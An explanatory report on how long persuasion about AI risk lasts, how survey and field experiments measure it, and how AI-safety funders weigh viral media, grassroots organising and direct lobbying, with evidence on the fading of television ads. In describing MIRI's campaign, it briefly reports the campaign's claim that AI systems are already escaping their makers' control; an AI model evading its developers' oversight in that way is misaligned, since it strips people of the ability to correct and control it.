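# How long persuasion about AI risk lasts, and how to measure what advocacy achieves

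## What AI-risk advocacy tries to change and how lasting persuasion is measured

AI-risk advocacy is organised work to persuade the public and lawmakers that advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and that governments should act to prevent it. The harms range from lost jobs to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Advocacy groups pay for videos, books, advertisements, local organising and briefings for lawmakers. Most of them try to change minds in order to change policy, for example to secure mandatory safety standards or a halt to the most powerful systems. A funder choosing between these activities would like to know how long a change of mind lasts and whether it influences lawmakers. Researchers can measure how long it lasts with some confidence, but its influence on lawmakers is much harder to establish.

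### From spending to a decision

A campaign aimed at the public works in several steps. It pays for exposure, for example by getting people to see a video. Some viewers change a belief, such as whether people could lose control of AI. The issue may then gain salience, which is how much weight people give it relative to other issues, regardless of which side they take. People who give it enough weight may act by signing, writing, joining or voting. Organisers call moving people from concern to action mobilisation. Enough action puts pressure on lawmakers, which sometimes leads to a decision.

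Campaigns lose some of their effect at every step from exposure to action. Suppose a group pays to put a video in front of a million people and a fifth of them watch it. If the video changes the minds of 10% of viewers, 20,000 people hold a new view. If 30% of them still hold it a month later, 6,000 remain. If one in fifty of those people then writes to a lawmaker, the campaign has produced 120 letters. These numbers are invented, but the shares multiply in real campaigns too, so halving any one of them halves the number of letters. The social psychologist William McGuire divided the mental part of this process into twelve steps, beginning with exposure and attention, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for development communication workers.

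The links closest to the decision are the hardest to trace. Teles and Schmitt, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2011), wrote of the "complex, foggy chains of causality" in politics and compared two American campaigns. Advocates of health-care reform worked for decades, spent hundreds of millions of dollars and won the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Advocates of cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on carbon emissions, worked for more than a decade with the help of an Oscar-winning film by a former vice president, a coalition of well-funded environmental groups and substantial support from large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Both campaigns had plenty of exposure, and Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might be mainly luck.

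Some advocacy skips most of the chain. A briefing for a senator's staff reaches people close to the decision, and whether it works depends little on how many voters have seen a video.

### Public opinion in autumn 2026

Many Americans already believe much of what AI-risk advocates hope to persuade them of. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control.

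*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, because the wording of a single poll can mislead. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser used only surveys that recruit respondents at random. He left out polls of online panels that anyone can join, citing an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

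Support for particular rules looks broader still in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy body. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. Eighty-six per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Some answers depended heavily on the alternative offered. For example, 57% would ban a local data centre if it came with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban it if it came with mandatory safeguards.

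Advocates now often address people who already agree with them, which limits the change in agreement that an experiment can detect. If 86% of people already accept a statement, a video can raise agreement by at most 14 points. Most of what advocacy can still change is how important people consider the issue and whether they act on it, and agreement with a poll statement is a poor predictor of either.

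### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit a large number of people and randomly assign some of them to see a message. The rest form a comparison group that sees either nothing or a placebo (something on an unrelated subject). Because assignment is random, the groups start out similar in age, politics and interest in AI, apart from chance differences. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the political research network EGAP, explains that researchers can then treat a difference in the groups' later answers as an effect of the message.

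The immediate effect is the difference between the two groups right after exposure. Researchers usually report it in percentage points for yes-or-no questions, and often in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread, for questions answered on a scale. To learn how much of the effect lasts, they send the same participants a recontact survey days or months later and compare the groups again.

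The table gives results from an invented experiment on a video that argues for mandatory safety tests of AI systems. Each figure is the share of a group that supports the tests.

| | Before | Right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the video | 40% | 50% | 47% |
| Comparison group | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Effect of the video | – | 10 points | 3 points |

The retention share is the part of the immediate effect still present at the later survey:

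retention share = later effect ÷ immediate effect = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, uses this ratio, the retention share, instead of the older practice of classifying effects as either persistent or not. He also notes that the retention share can be 100% even when everyone who was persuaded at first has changed back. This would happen if a video immediately persuaded half the participants, who then all reverted, while the other half were persuaded during the following week, leaving the group average the same at both times. The ratio can't be computed for a single person, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the video. It is also erratic when the immediate effect is close to zero, because the calculation then divides by a tiny, uncertain number.

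A retention share applies to one date. To project further, researchers need the half-life, the time in which the fading part of an effect falls by half. If L is the part that lasts, F the part that fades and h the half-life in days, then

effect after t days = L + F × (½)^(t/h)

Two surveys are too few to determine the shape of this curve. In the example, the video's effect fell from 10 points to 3 in one month. If the whole effect is fading, its half-life is about 17 days, and only 0.3 points will remain after three months. But the same results would appear if 2.5 points were permanent and the other 7.5 were fading with a half-life of just under eight days. In that case about 2.5 points would remain after three months, roughly nine times as much. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a third survey. In an experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, Coppock found that 52% of the effect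 remained after 10 days and 50% after 30. If the effect had kept fading at the pace of the first 10 days, only about 14% would have remained after 30.

### What drop-out does to a recontact survey

Some participants never answer the later survey, and the most obvious result is a less precise estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between two percentages near 50 has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, already larger than the 3-point effect left in the example. If half the participants drop out, the margin grows to about 6.2 points, and the same 3 points would be compatible with no effect or with an effect of 9. Coppock cites a study by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson in which a message moved opinion by 0.71 on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, when about half the sample completed the follow-up, the effect was 0.41. That figure did not differ significantly from either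 zero or 0.71, so the study could not show whether the effect had lasted.

Drop-out can also make a message that persuades nobody appear to work. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 supporters and 500 opponents of regulation, and one group watches a video that changes nobody's mind. The video irritates 100 of the opponents so much that they ignore the later survey, while everyone else replies. Supporters then make up 500 of the 900 viewers who answered, or 56%, against 50% in the comparison group, so the analyst finds an effect of almost 6 points. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, give the example of telephone calls in favour of Hillary Clinton discouraging Donald Trump's supporters from answering later surveys.

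To guard against bias from dropout, researchers usually survey participants before anyone sees the message. They can then check whether the people who came back in one group resembled those who came back in the other. Coppock also calculates the immediate effect only among people who answered the later survey, so that the immediate and later effects he compares come from the same participants. This assumes that the message did not influence who came back. His retention shares apply only to the sort of people who answer a second survey, and on a subject like AI, those people may well be more interested than most.

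### Why before-and-after studies mislead

A cheaper method is to ask an audience the same question before and after a film or a talk and report the rise. In the table above, support among people who saw the video rose from 40% to 47% in a month. A before-and-after study would attribute all 7 points to the video, but support also rose 4 points among people who never saw it. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social programmes, says such a study is valid only if nothing but the programme changed the outcome over the period. Opinion on AI rarely meets that condition. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By 2026, as Roser notes, the ratio was more than five to one. The news has been moving opinion in the direction advocates want, so a study without a comparison group will tend to attribute the effect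 of the news to the campaign.

Scores can rise even without any news or persuasion. Marsden and Torgerson (2012), in *Single group, pre- and post-test research designs*, discuss several causes, including the effect of having taken the test before and regression to the mean. Regression to the mean occurs when researchers pick people for their extreme first answers. Some of those answers were extreme by chance, so the same people tend to answer closer to the average the second time. An organiser who invites only the least worried people to a workshop will see some of them report more worry afterwards, whatever the speaker says. As an example from medicine of how large such changes can be, the textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review by Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before receiving any treatment.

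Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which social scientists call a demand effect. This is a minor problem in randomised online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random portion of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results, even when the researchers offered money for the expected answer. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the later evidence and concluded that good design is usually enough to deal with the problem.

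That reassurance probably does not extend to a feedback form at the end of a workshop. Mummolo and Peterson write that demand effects in laboratory studies come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, and an online survey has no researcher present. A speaker who argues for an hour that AI is dangerous and then collects the forms is giving obvious cues in person.

Finally, people who come to a talk on AI risk are likely to be more interested in the subject than people who stay at home, and perhaps easier to persuade, so a change in their answers is a poor guide to how the general public would respond. Comparing them with people who did not attend does not solve this, because the two groups would probably have given different answers even without the talk.

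### Survey experiments and field experiments

A survey experiment is a randomised study in which recruited participants must see a message and then answer questions. It is cheap and precise, but it doesn't measure whether people would watch or read the message outside the study, where many would scroll past it. In a field experiment, people encounter the message in ordinary life, through the post, an online advertisement or a canvasser at the door. Researchers measure their opinions separately, often in a survey that appears unrelated to the message.

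Realistic field experiments are expensive, as Broockman and colleagues show with a worked example. Canvassers try to reach everyone in the treatment group but find only 20% of them at home. If the conversation moves those people by 5 points, the difference between the full treatment and comparison groups is only 1 point (5 × 0.20). The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people, or about 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200. At $3 per attempted visit and $5 per response, the cost rises from $20,800 to $520,000, even if everyone answers the survey. If only one person in ten answers, canvassers have to try 400,000 doors, and the visits alone cost $1.2 million.

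Broockman and colleagues propose a design that avoids most of this expense. Researchers first write to registered voters and invite them to take an online baseline survey with several questions on the subject. Canvassers then visit only the people who replied, and talk to a random half of them about the issue and to the other half about something unrelated, as a placebo. Researchers send the follow-up survey only to people in either half who opened the door. The placebo conversation shows which members of the comparison group would have been home to hear the real message. In their example, the cost of a study falls from over $1 million to about $20,000.

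An online advertiser can sometimes do something similar by showing the comparison group an unrelated advertisement. A bestselling book or popular film is harder to test this way, because researchers don't control who sees it. The nearest substitute is to pay a random selection of people to read or watch it, which is close to a survey experiment.

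## Three views on where advocacy money should go

Groups that pay for AI-risk advocacy have few experiments of this kind to guide them. One proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, states that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Advocates and funders therefore rely on theories of how persuasion works, and they hold three main views on what to fund. Some want to back many attempts at a hit, meaning a book, film or video that reaches far more people than is typical for its kind. Others prefer sustained programmes, which repeatedly reach much the same people through regular content or organising. A third group would fund talking directly to lawmakers and their staff.

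These views differ mostly on where the next dollar would do the most good, and few organisations follow only one of them. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), both pays YouTube creators and lobbies parliaments.

### Who pays

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026). The most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through the foundation Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Their money helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Little of it paid for advocacy. In 2025,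 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million that donors spent on AI safety each year. That is 2.5%, but the guess was rough, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%.

Much more money arrived with the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Committees that favour AI safety and populist committees critical of the industry together spent $44.4 million of this, and committees on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. A year earlier the industry had looked far stronger. Its super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the venture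 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had gone a whole quarter without a new donation, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

Future funding depends heavily on the AI companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One person Chen consulted thought there was at least a 10% chance that the leading companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A crash of that size would hurt a programme that needs yearly funding more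 than a film that a donor has already paid for.

### Many attempts at a hit

Supporters of hits point out that audience sizes are extremely uneven. Online video appears to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few videos get most of the views. By the Inquirer's figures, one video that ControlAI paid an established creator to make drew about 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators are a big part of how people now get information.

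Several funders have acted on this idea. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI-safety non-profit, funded 30 media projects in roughly a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. Some had previously made videos about romance novels or climate change. Creators don't always share their sponsors' fears. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

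A simple calculation shows why someone might fund 30 projects and expect nearly all of them to fail. Suppose each has a 2% chance of becoming a hit. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

With 100 projects, the chance of at least one success rises to 87%. A funder who could pick out projects with a 10% chance each would need only 30 to reach 96%. The percentages are invented, and the formula assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, but they might all fail together if the public grew tired of the subject.

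The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, has a similar attitude to all its work. In *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, its staff told donors that they wanted to be free to try "a bunch of different weird things", each with a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one". Donations had recently helped pay for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, and for its launch campaign.

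A hit may also change what people can say without embarrassment. MIRI's communications manager wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that several people had advised the institute to be more diplomatic and less bold. The head of CeSIA, a French AI-safety think tank, argued for boldness in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The post argues that avoiding the words "superintelligence" and "extinction" prevents any shift in the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. It also credits *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control, with reaching some of the people who matter most for AI policy. If a hit has effects like these, the average change of opinion among its audience is a poor measure of its value.

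MIRI's latest attempt is an advertising campaign, launched in November 2026 with the agency Don't Panic. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. According to these "terms", AI systems are already escaping their makers' control, the companies don't understand how the systems work, and the technology will very likely kill everyone. Visitors can open the news reports and sources behind each claim, watch a short film and sign a public refusal. MIRI also planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York, according to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. MIRI's chief executive said the campaign would let people "see what they're being signed up for, and say no".

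rcc doubted that it would persuade anyone new to the subject. The film doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would lead to extinction, so its emotional appeal supports only the idea that extinction is bad, which viewers already believe. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because a lack of advertisements suggests that very few people care.

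The replies make sense if the campaign's purpose is to raise salience among people who are already worried, and polls from autumn 2026 suggest there are plenty. In that case, salience and mobilisation are better measures of its success than agreement. The sign-up form is a start, since it records each person's town and an email address, which lets MIRI count each person once. But many signers would have agreed with the campaign before they saw it. MIRI could make the campaign a field experiment by choosing at random which towns' cinemas showed the film, then comparing sign-ups per head between towns.

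Another campaign connected with the book limits the damage if it fails. People who sign the *March to Stop Superintelligence* pledge promise to march only if 100,000 others do, because the organisers believe small marches "can send the wrong message". Until then, the organisers spend little and avoid revealing weak support, but they also achieve little.

The case for funding hits depends on how quickly their effects fade. If a video's effect halves every two weeks, ten million views in March will have almost no effect on a vote in November, unless the video also changed something besides its viewers' opinions, such as the questions journalists ask politicians. Funders who back hits are also hard to judge by their track records. If each project has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, a funder who backs 30 has a 55% chance of getting none, so a run of failures is weak evidence that the funder chose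 badly.

### The same message many times

In a post, the head of CeSIA recommends both viral media and repeated contact but considers repetition essential: "One exposure is not enough; repetition is how you convince." The post cites a well-known experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If a conversation with a voter's full attention does so little, half an hour with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities should do almost nothing. The post also relies on agenda-setting research, which finds that issues become priorities after they appear repeatedly, through several channels and from several people.

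The post therefore criticizes funders for treating repetition as redundancy. A second research paper with the same finding may add little, but the post argues that in politics people change their minds because several independent voices tell them the same thing. When colleagues said that other groups already "covered" an institution, the coverage sometimes turned out to be one talk by one person in 2023.

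The argument has a gap, because the doorstep experiment shows only that one conversation has a small effect. Ten conversations might have ten times the effect, or the second might only remind people of what they heard in the first.

Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts more weight on who is speaking. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that people learn which views are reasonable by listening to smart people they trust, so readers should tell friends, family and colleagues about their worries and post about them repeatedly. Wiblin accepts that large majorities already think AI is moving dangerously fast: "What's missing is that it isn't yet extremely important to them." On this view, a sustained programme is mainly a way to make the issue more important to people. Each person who speaks up makes it easier for others to do so, and Wiblin believes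 this cascade has already begun.

Grassroots groups try to organise this kind of contact. Vael Gates, who founded one of them, Humans in Control, surveyed the field in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026). Gates considers grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, given its urgency and potential, and says more money would be useful within weeks. Most of the groups wrote their own summaries for the survey, and nobody checked these independently, so the survey is better evidence of the groups' aims than of their achievements.

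Humans in Control is an example of a sustained programme. Its employees find and train volunteers who can each build and run a team, a structure organisers call a snowflake. According to *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026), the group is building teams in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who haven't settled their positions. It wants the next president to take executive action on AI in early 2029. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director in August.

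Campus chapters are fairly cheap. The larger budget in Manifund's *Student organizing program for Humans in Control* is $75,000 for up to about ten chapters, including training, travel and administration. At ten chapters, that is $7,500 each, so the $100,000 that FLI planned to spend on media each month would pay for about 13. It is unclear how long a chapter would survive without further money. When PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, published *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, it had funds only until October. One reader asked whether the volunteers in local chapters knew this.

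Supporters of sustained programmes can accept that persuasion fades quickly, because the next contact is meant to restore it. But they must assume that repeated contacts add up or at least maintain an effect, that the same people keep coming back, and that the funding continues. They also need time, and Gates's beliefs that grassroots work takes time and that little time is left to slow AI down are hard to reconcile.

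Humans in Control proposes to judge itself by whether volunteers stay, take on responsibility and build teams that carry on without close direction from staff. These are sensible signs of a healthy organisation, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mind. The people who remain after a year are probably those who cared most at the start, so surveying them would make almost any programme look persuasive. The student budget sets aside $4,000 for data, reporting and evaluation, which wouldn't pay for much of a randomised trial. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI volunteer who works in IT automation admitted that the chapter's metrics were vaguer than the ones used in their day job, and that the chapter was still working out how to track which actions worked.

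### Straight to the people who decide

Those who favour direct lobbying point out how few people make policy. The CeSIA post puts the number at about 100 people who set the direction and 1,000 around them, including advisers, legislative staff and leading journalists. Its author estimates that most of them have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The post describes a ladder that a policymaker has to climb:

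- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem
- Level 1: convinced that the existential risk is real
- Level 2: actively pushing for safety
- Level 3: pushing for it even alone or at some cost

Forty current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, and the author counts roughly three at Level 3. Industry also gets far more of policymakers' attention than civil society does. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

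ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for preventing the risk of extinction by "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". The group asks politicians to support its statement publicly, and an early version of its campaign page, *Our Campaign*, already listed two dozen British parliamentarians and officials. Samuel Buteau, ControlAI's only representative in Canada, followed the same plan. According to the CeSIA post, he brought together a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed the statement, and his work triggered a series of hearings on superintelligence. A signature is easy to verify and has a date, which makes it a better measure than a lobbyist's impression of a meeting. But it doesn't show what would have happened without the campaign, since some of the signers may have been about to speak up anyway.

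The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried direct lobbying in Washington and ran out of money in 2025. It wanted Congress to license the most powerful AI systems after independent audits. Its director estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one meeting could match the time a staffer gives the subject in a year. In two years CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. It also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases.

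People who knew CAIP still disagree about why it closed. Several said CAIP was mostly to blame because it hired too quickly and ended up with people in the wrong jobs and too little technical expertise. Others blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard. Some funders worried that a weak group would use up staffers' limited time for the subject, or that clumsy lobbying would make AI a partisan issue or lock in bad rules. CAIP's defenders answered that AI was becoming a political issue regardless, and that one good event tends to make a lawmaker more willing to attend the next. The head of CeSIA thought CAIP's strategy was sound and called its numbers "impressive".

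American tax law is a further obstacle. Donors can't deduct gifts to the kind of non-profit that can lobby without tight limits, and many foundations can't give to these groups at all. The groups can therefore struggle to raise money even if they do good work.

CAIP's closure is weak evidence about whether lobbying works. Neither CAIP nor the funders who turned it down had a measurement of its effect, and a former employee said they didn't really know whether CAIP had made a difference. The meetings and endorsements show that its staff were busy and that some offices took them seriously. The three edits are stronger evidence because someone could compare the drafts before and after, but a bill's wording matters only if the bill passes.

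Direct lobbying only has to persuade a few people, but they have to stay persuaded for a long time. A lawmaker has to remember the argument when a vote comes, perhaps years later, and the staffer who heard it may have left by then. Lobbyists therefore have to keep going back, which makes good lobbying much like a sustained programme with a very small audience.

The small audience also makes experiments difficult. Even if researchers briefed a random half of the 535 members of Congress and all 535 then answered a survey, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 8.5 points for a question that splits members about evenly. Researchers also could not expect every member to reply. Supporters of direct lobbying have to rely on other evidence, such as signatures, hearings and changes to bills, and judge what caused them.

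### What each side says against the others

Many lobbyists and organisers think hits raise awareness that then goes unused. Richard Ngo, whose argument the CeSIA post discusses, warns that without concrete proposals, alarm can even speed up the AI race, as when worried people founded OpenAI. The post's author partly agrees but believes that advocates now have clear demands ready. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argued that the AI-safety community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could channel people's fear and anger into politics.

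The objection to relying on organisers is that they are too slow and too few. A successful video can reach a million people in days, while a volunteer team reaches a few dozen in an evening. Humans in Control lists first among the ways it could fail that in-person organising may grow too slowly to matter in the 2028 campaign. Its answer is to run remote programmes alongside the local chapters and concentrate on states where even a small group will attract candidates' attention.

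Lobbyists object to all advocacy aimed at the public, including the super PACs' work. The head of CeSIA welcomes the election spending but notes that it rarely reaches the 100 to 1,000 people who can most affect the outcome. Public opinion is many steps away from a decision, and any rule that results still needs officials who understand why they should enforce it.

Those who work on public opinion answer that politicians act when their voters care. Politicians are "very scared of public opinion", in Wiblin's words, and especially of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. A well-briefed lawmaker whose voters are indifferent loses nothing by waiting. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a conclusion that most AI-safety advocacy has been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing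 advocacy* reaches a similar conclusion from conversations with about 30 people, mainly in the UK. Some of them worked for grassroots campaigns, so their support for more public campaigning is unsurprising.

Access to officials can also make advocates timid. The CeSIA post describes how around ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The groups feared that officials would dismiss the whole submission if it named a risk the officials disagreed with, so the final text named none, and CeSIA declined to sign. The author admits that CeSIA had also removed the risks page from its own website, and now regrets it.

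### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values and temperament, but five factual questions would settle much of it.

Where advocacy money should go depends partly on how quickly persuasion fades. If most of a message's effect is gone within weeks, even a popular one has to arrive just before a decision or leave behind more than changed opinions to be useful. If half the effect lasts a year, paying to reach the same people every month looks wasteful.

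Another question is whether exposures add up. Suppose a monthly video raises support for safety tests by 2 points each time, and half of the accumulated gain fades before the next one. Support is 2 points higher right after the first video, 3 after the second and 3.5 after the third, and the gain never passes 4 points. If each video instead only restores the original effect, the gain never passes 2 points. In both cases, most of the gain disappears within a few months once the videos stop.

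People who already worry about AI, people who have never thought about it and legislative staff may also respond to different messages and forget them at different speeds. Most experiments recruit ordinary adults, so their results may be a poor guide to how a briefing affects legislative staff.

The cost of pursuing hits depends heavily on whether anyone can pick them in advance. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told the Inquirer that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it drew 10 million views. He had the skill to fix it, but only after misjudging it the first time. If creators can learn from such cases, funders can back fewer and better projects; otherwise, they have to fund many and hope that some succeed.

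Finally, public concern may not reach policy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5% of respondents in an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres, unprompted, as the most important issue for their vote. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both figures can be right, because someone can consider an issue major without ranking it first. Whether lawmakers think they can safely ignore AI may therefore depend on which poll they read.

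## How fast the effect of a single message or advertising campaign fades

How quickly a message's effect fades depends heavily on the kind of message. In large randomised experiments, television advertisements that people saw in ordinary life lost nearly all their effect within days, while newspaper opinion pieces that people read for a study kept about half of theirs for a month. AI-risk groups pay for both kinds of message, so the reason for the difference matters to them.

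### Television advertising in ordinary life

In January 2006, researchers ran an experiment with about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, who was running for re-election. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the first large-scale experiment on paid political advertising. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, the researchers randomised the start date in 18 of 20 media markets (areas that receive the same stations) and also varied the amount of television airtime at random. Every day, interviewers asked randomly chosen voters in each market whom they supported, without mentioning the advertisements.

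Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher on average in weeks when the television advertisements ran. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The heaviest advertising raised his standing by about 6 points while it ran, but none of that gain remained by the March primary. The radio advertisements had no significant effect at any time.

J-PAL calculates that advertising at the maximum volume cost less than $5 for each voter it shifted. The advertising cost about $3 million a week, and a shift of 5 points among 14 million voters is 700,000 people. The campaign would have to pay again the next week to keep them, because the effect fades once the advertising stops.

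The main advertisement gave viewers little to remember. It showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said how proud he was of the state. The effect of an advertisement that explained a policy might have lasted longer, and Kalla and Broockman tested that kind in *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2022). They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people, so each group served as a comparison for the other. The voters received a survey that appeared unrelated to the advertisements, either while they were still running, one day after they stopped or three days after.

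Voters recalled seeing the advertisements and remembered a fact from one of them, but three of the four barely changed anyone's opinion. The fourth did change opinions, but its effect was gone within a day. For an advocacy group, the three failures are arguably a bigger problem than the fading, because a group can deal with fading by advertising just before a decision, but timing doesn't help an advertisement that barely changes opinions in the first place.

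### The shape of the decline

The Texas researchers grouped their results by week, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted one day or six. Hill, Lo and colleagues measured the decline by day in *How Quickly We Forget* (2013). They matched about 12,000 telephone interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign with records of the advertisements aired in the 75 largest media markets. The study was not randomised, but the balance of advertising between George W. Bush and Al Gore varied by market and by day. The researchers could therefore test whether people's preferences followed the advertisements of that day, the previous week or the previous month, after allowing for party, past voting in the county and other differences.

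The advertisements had no detectable effect on the roughly 7% of people who watched no television news and probably watched little television at all. This makes it less likely that the results reflect other campaign activity in the same places.

Per viewing, advertisements shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of those shown over the previous six weeks, so most of the effect disappeared very quickly. But the older advertisements still had some effect, and it was only modestly smaller for those shown 11 to 42 days before the interview than for those shown in the ten days before it.

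No straight line fits both facts. If an effect falls by the same amount every day and half of it has gone after two days, all of it will have gone after four. A line shallow enough to leave 10% after six weeks would still leave 96% after two days. An exponential curve, in which the effect loses the same proportion each day, does a little better but still falls too slowly at first. Hill and colleagues got a closer match from curves that drop steeply and then flatten. One of these is a power curve, in which the share left after t days can be written

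share left = (1 + t)^(−d)

The estimated value of d for the presidential race is 0.62. The table compares the curve for this value with the same study's exponential curve, which has a half-life of 11 days, and with a straight line drawn to reach 10% at six weeks.

| Days since the advertisement | Straight line | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 88% | 51% |
| 7 | 85% | 64% | 28% |
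| 14 | 70% | 41% | 19% |
| 42 | 10% | 7% | 10% |

All three nearly agree at six weeks, but they differ enormously in the first fortnight.

Hill and colleagues put the half-life of a presidential advertisement at about four days, meaning the time in which the whole effect halves, including any part that lasts. The figure is rough. The half-life is two days on the power curve and 11 on the exponential one, and on another of their best-fitting curves 80% of the effect has gone after three days. The estimate of d has a standard error of 0.29, so values from about 0.05 to 1.19 are compatible with the data. Across that range, the effect left after six weeks would be anywhere from 83% to 1%. The comparison between same-day and older advertisements rules out very slow fading, but the size of the lasting remainder is much less certain than the usual summary of 5 to 10% suggests. Six weeks of data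 also can't show whether the remainder is permanent.

In less prominent elections, the effects were larger at first and disappeared sooner. Hill and colleagues studied 3,002 eligible voters in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. When one candidate ran twice as many advertisements in a day as the opponent, that day's advertising immediately moved the vote by about 2.5 points, compared with 0.5 points in the presidential race. The effect had a half-life of one to two days and was undetectable after about five. Few of these candidates advertised early, so a small lasting effect could have gone undetected.

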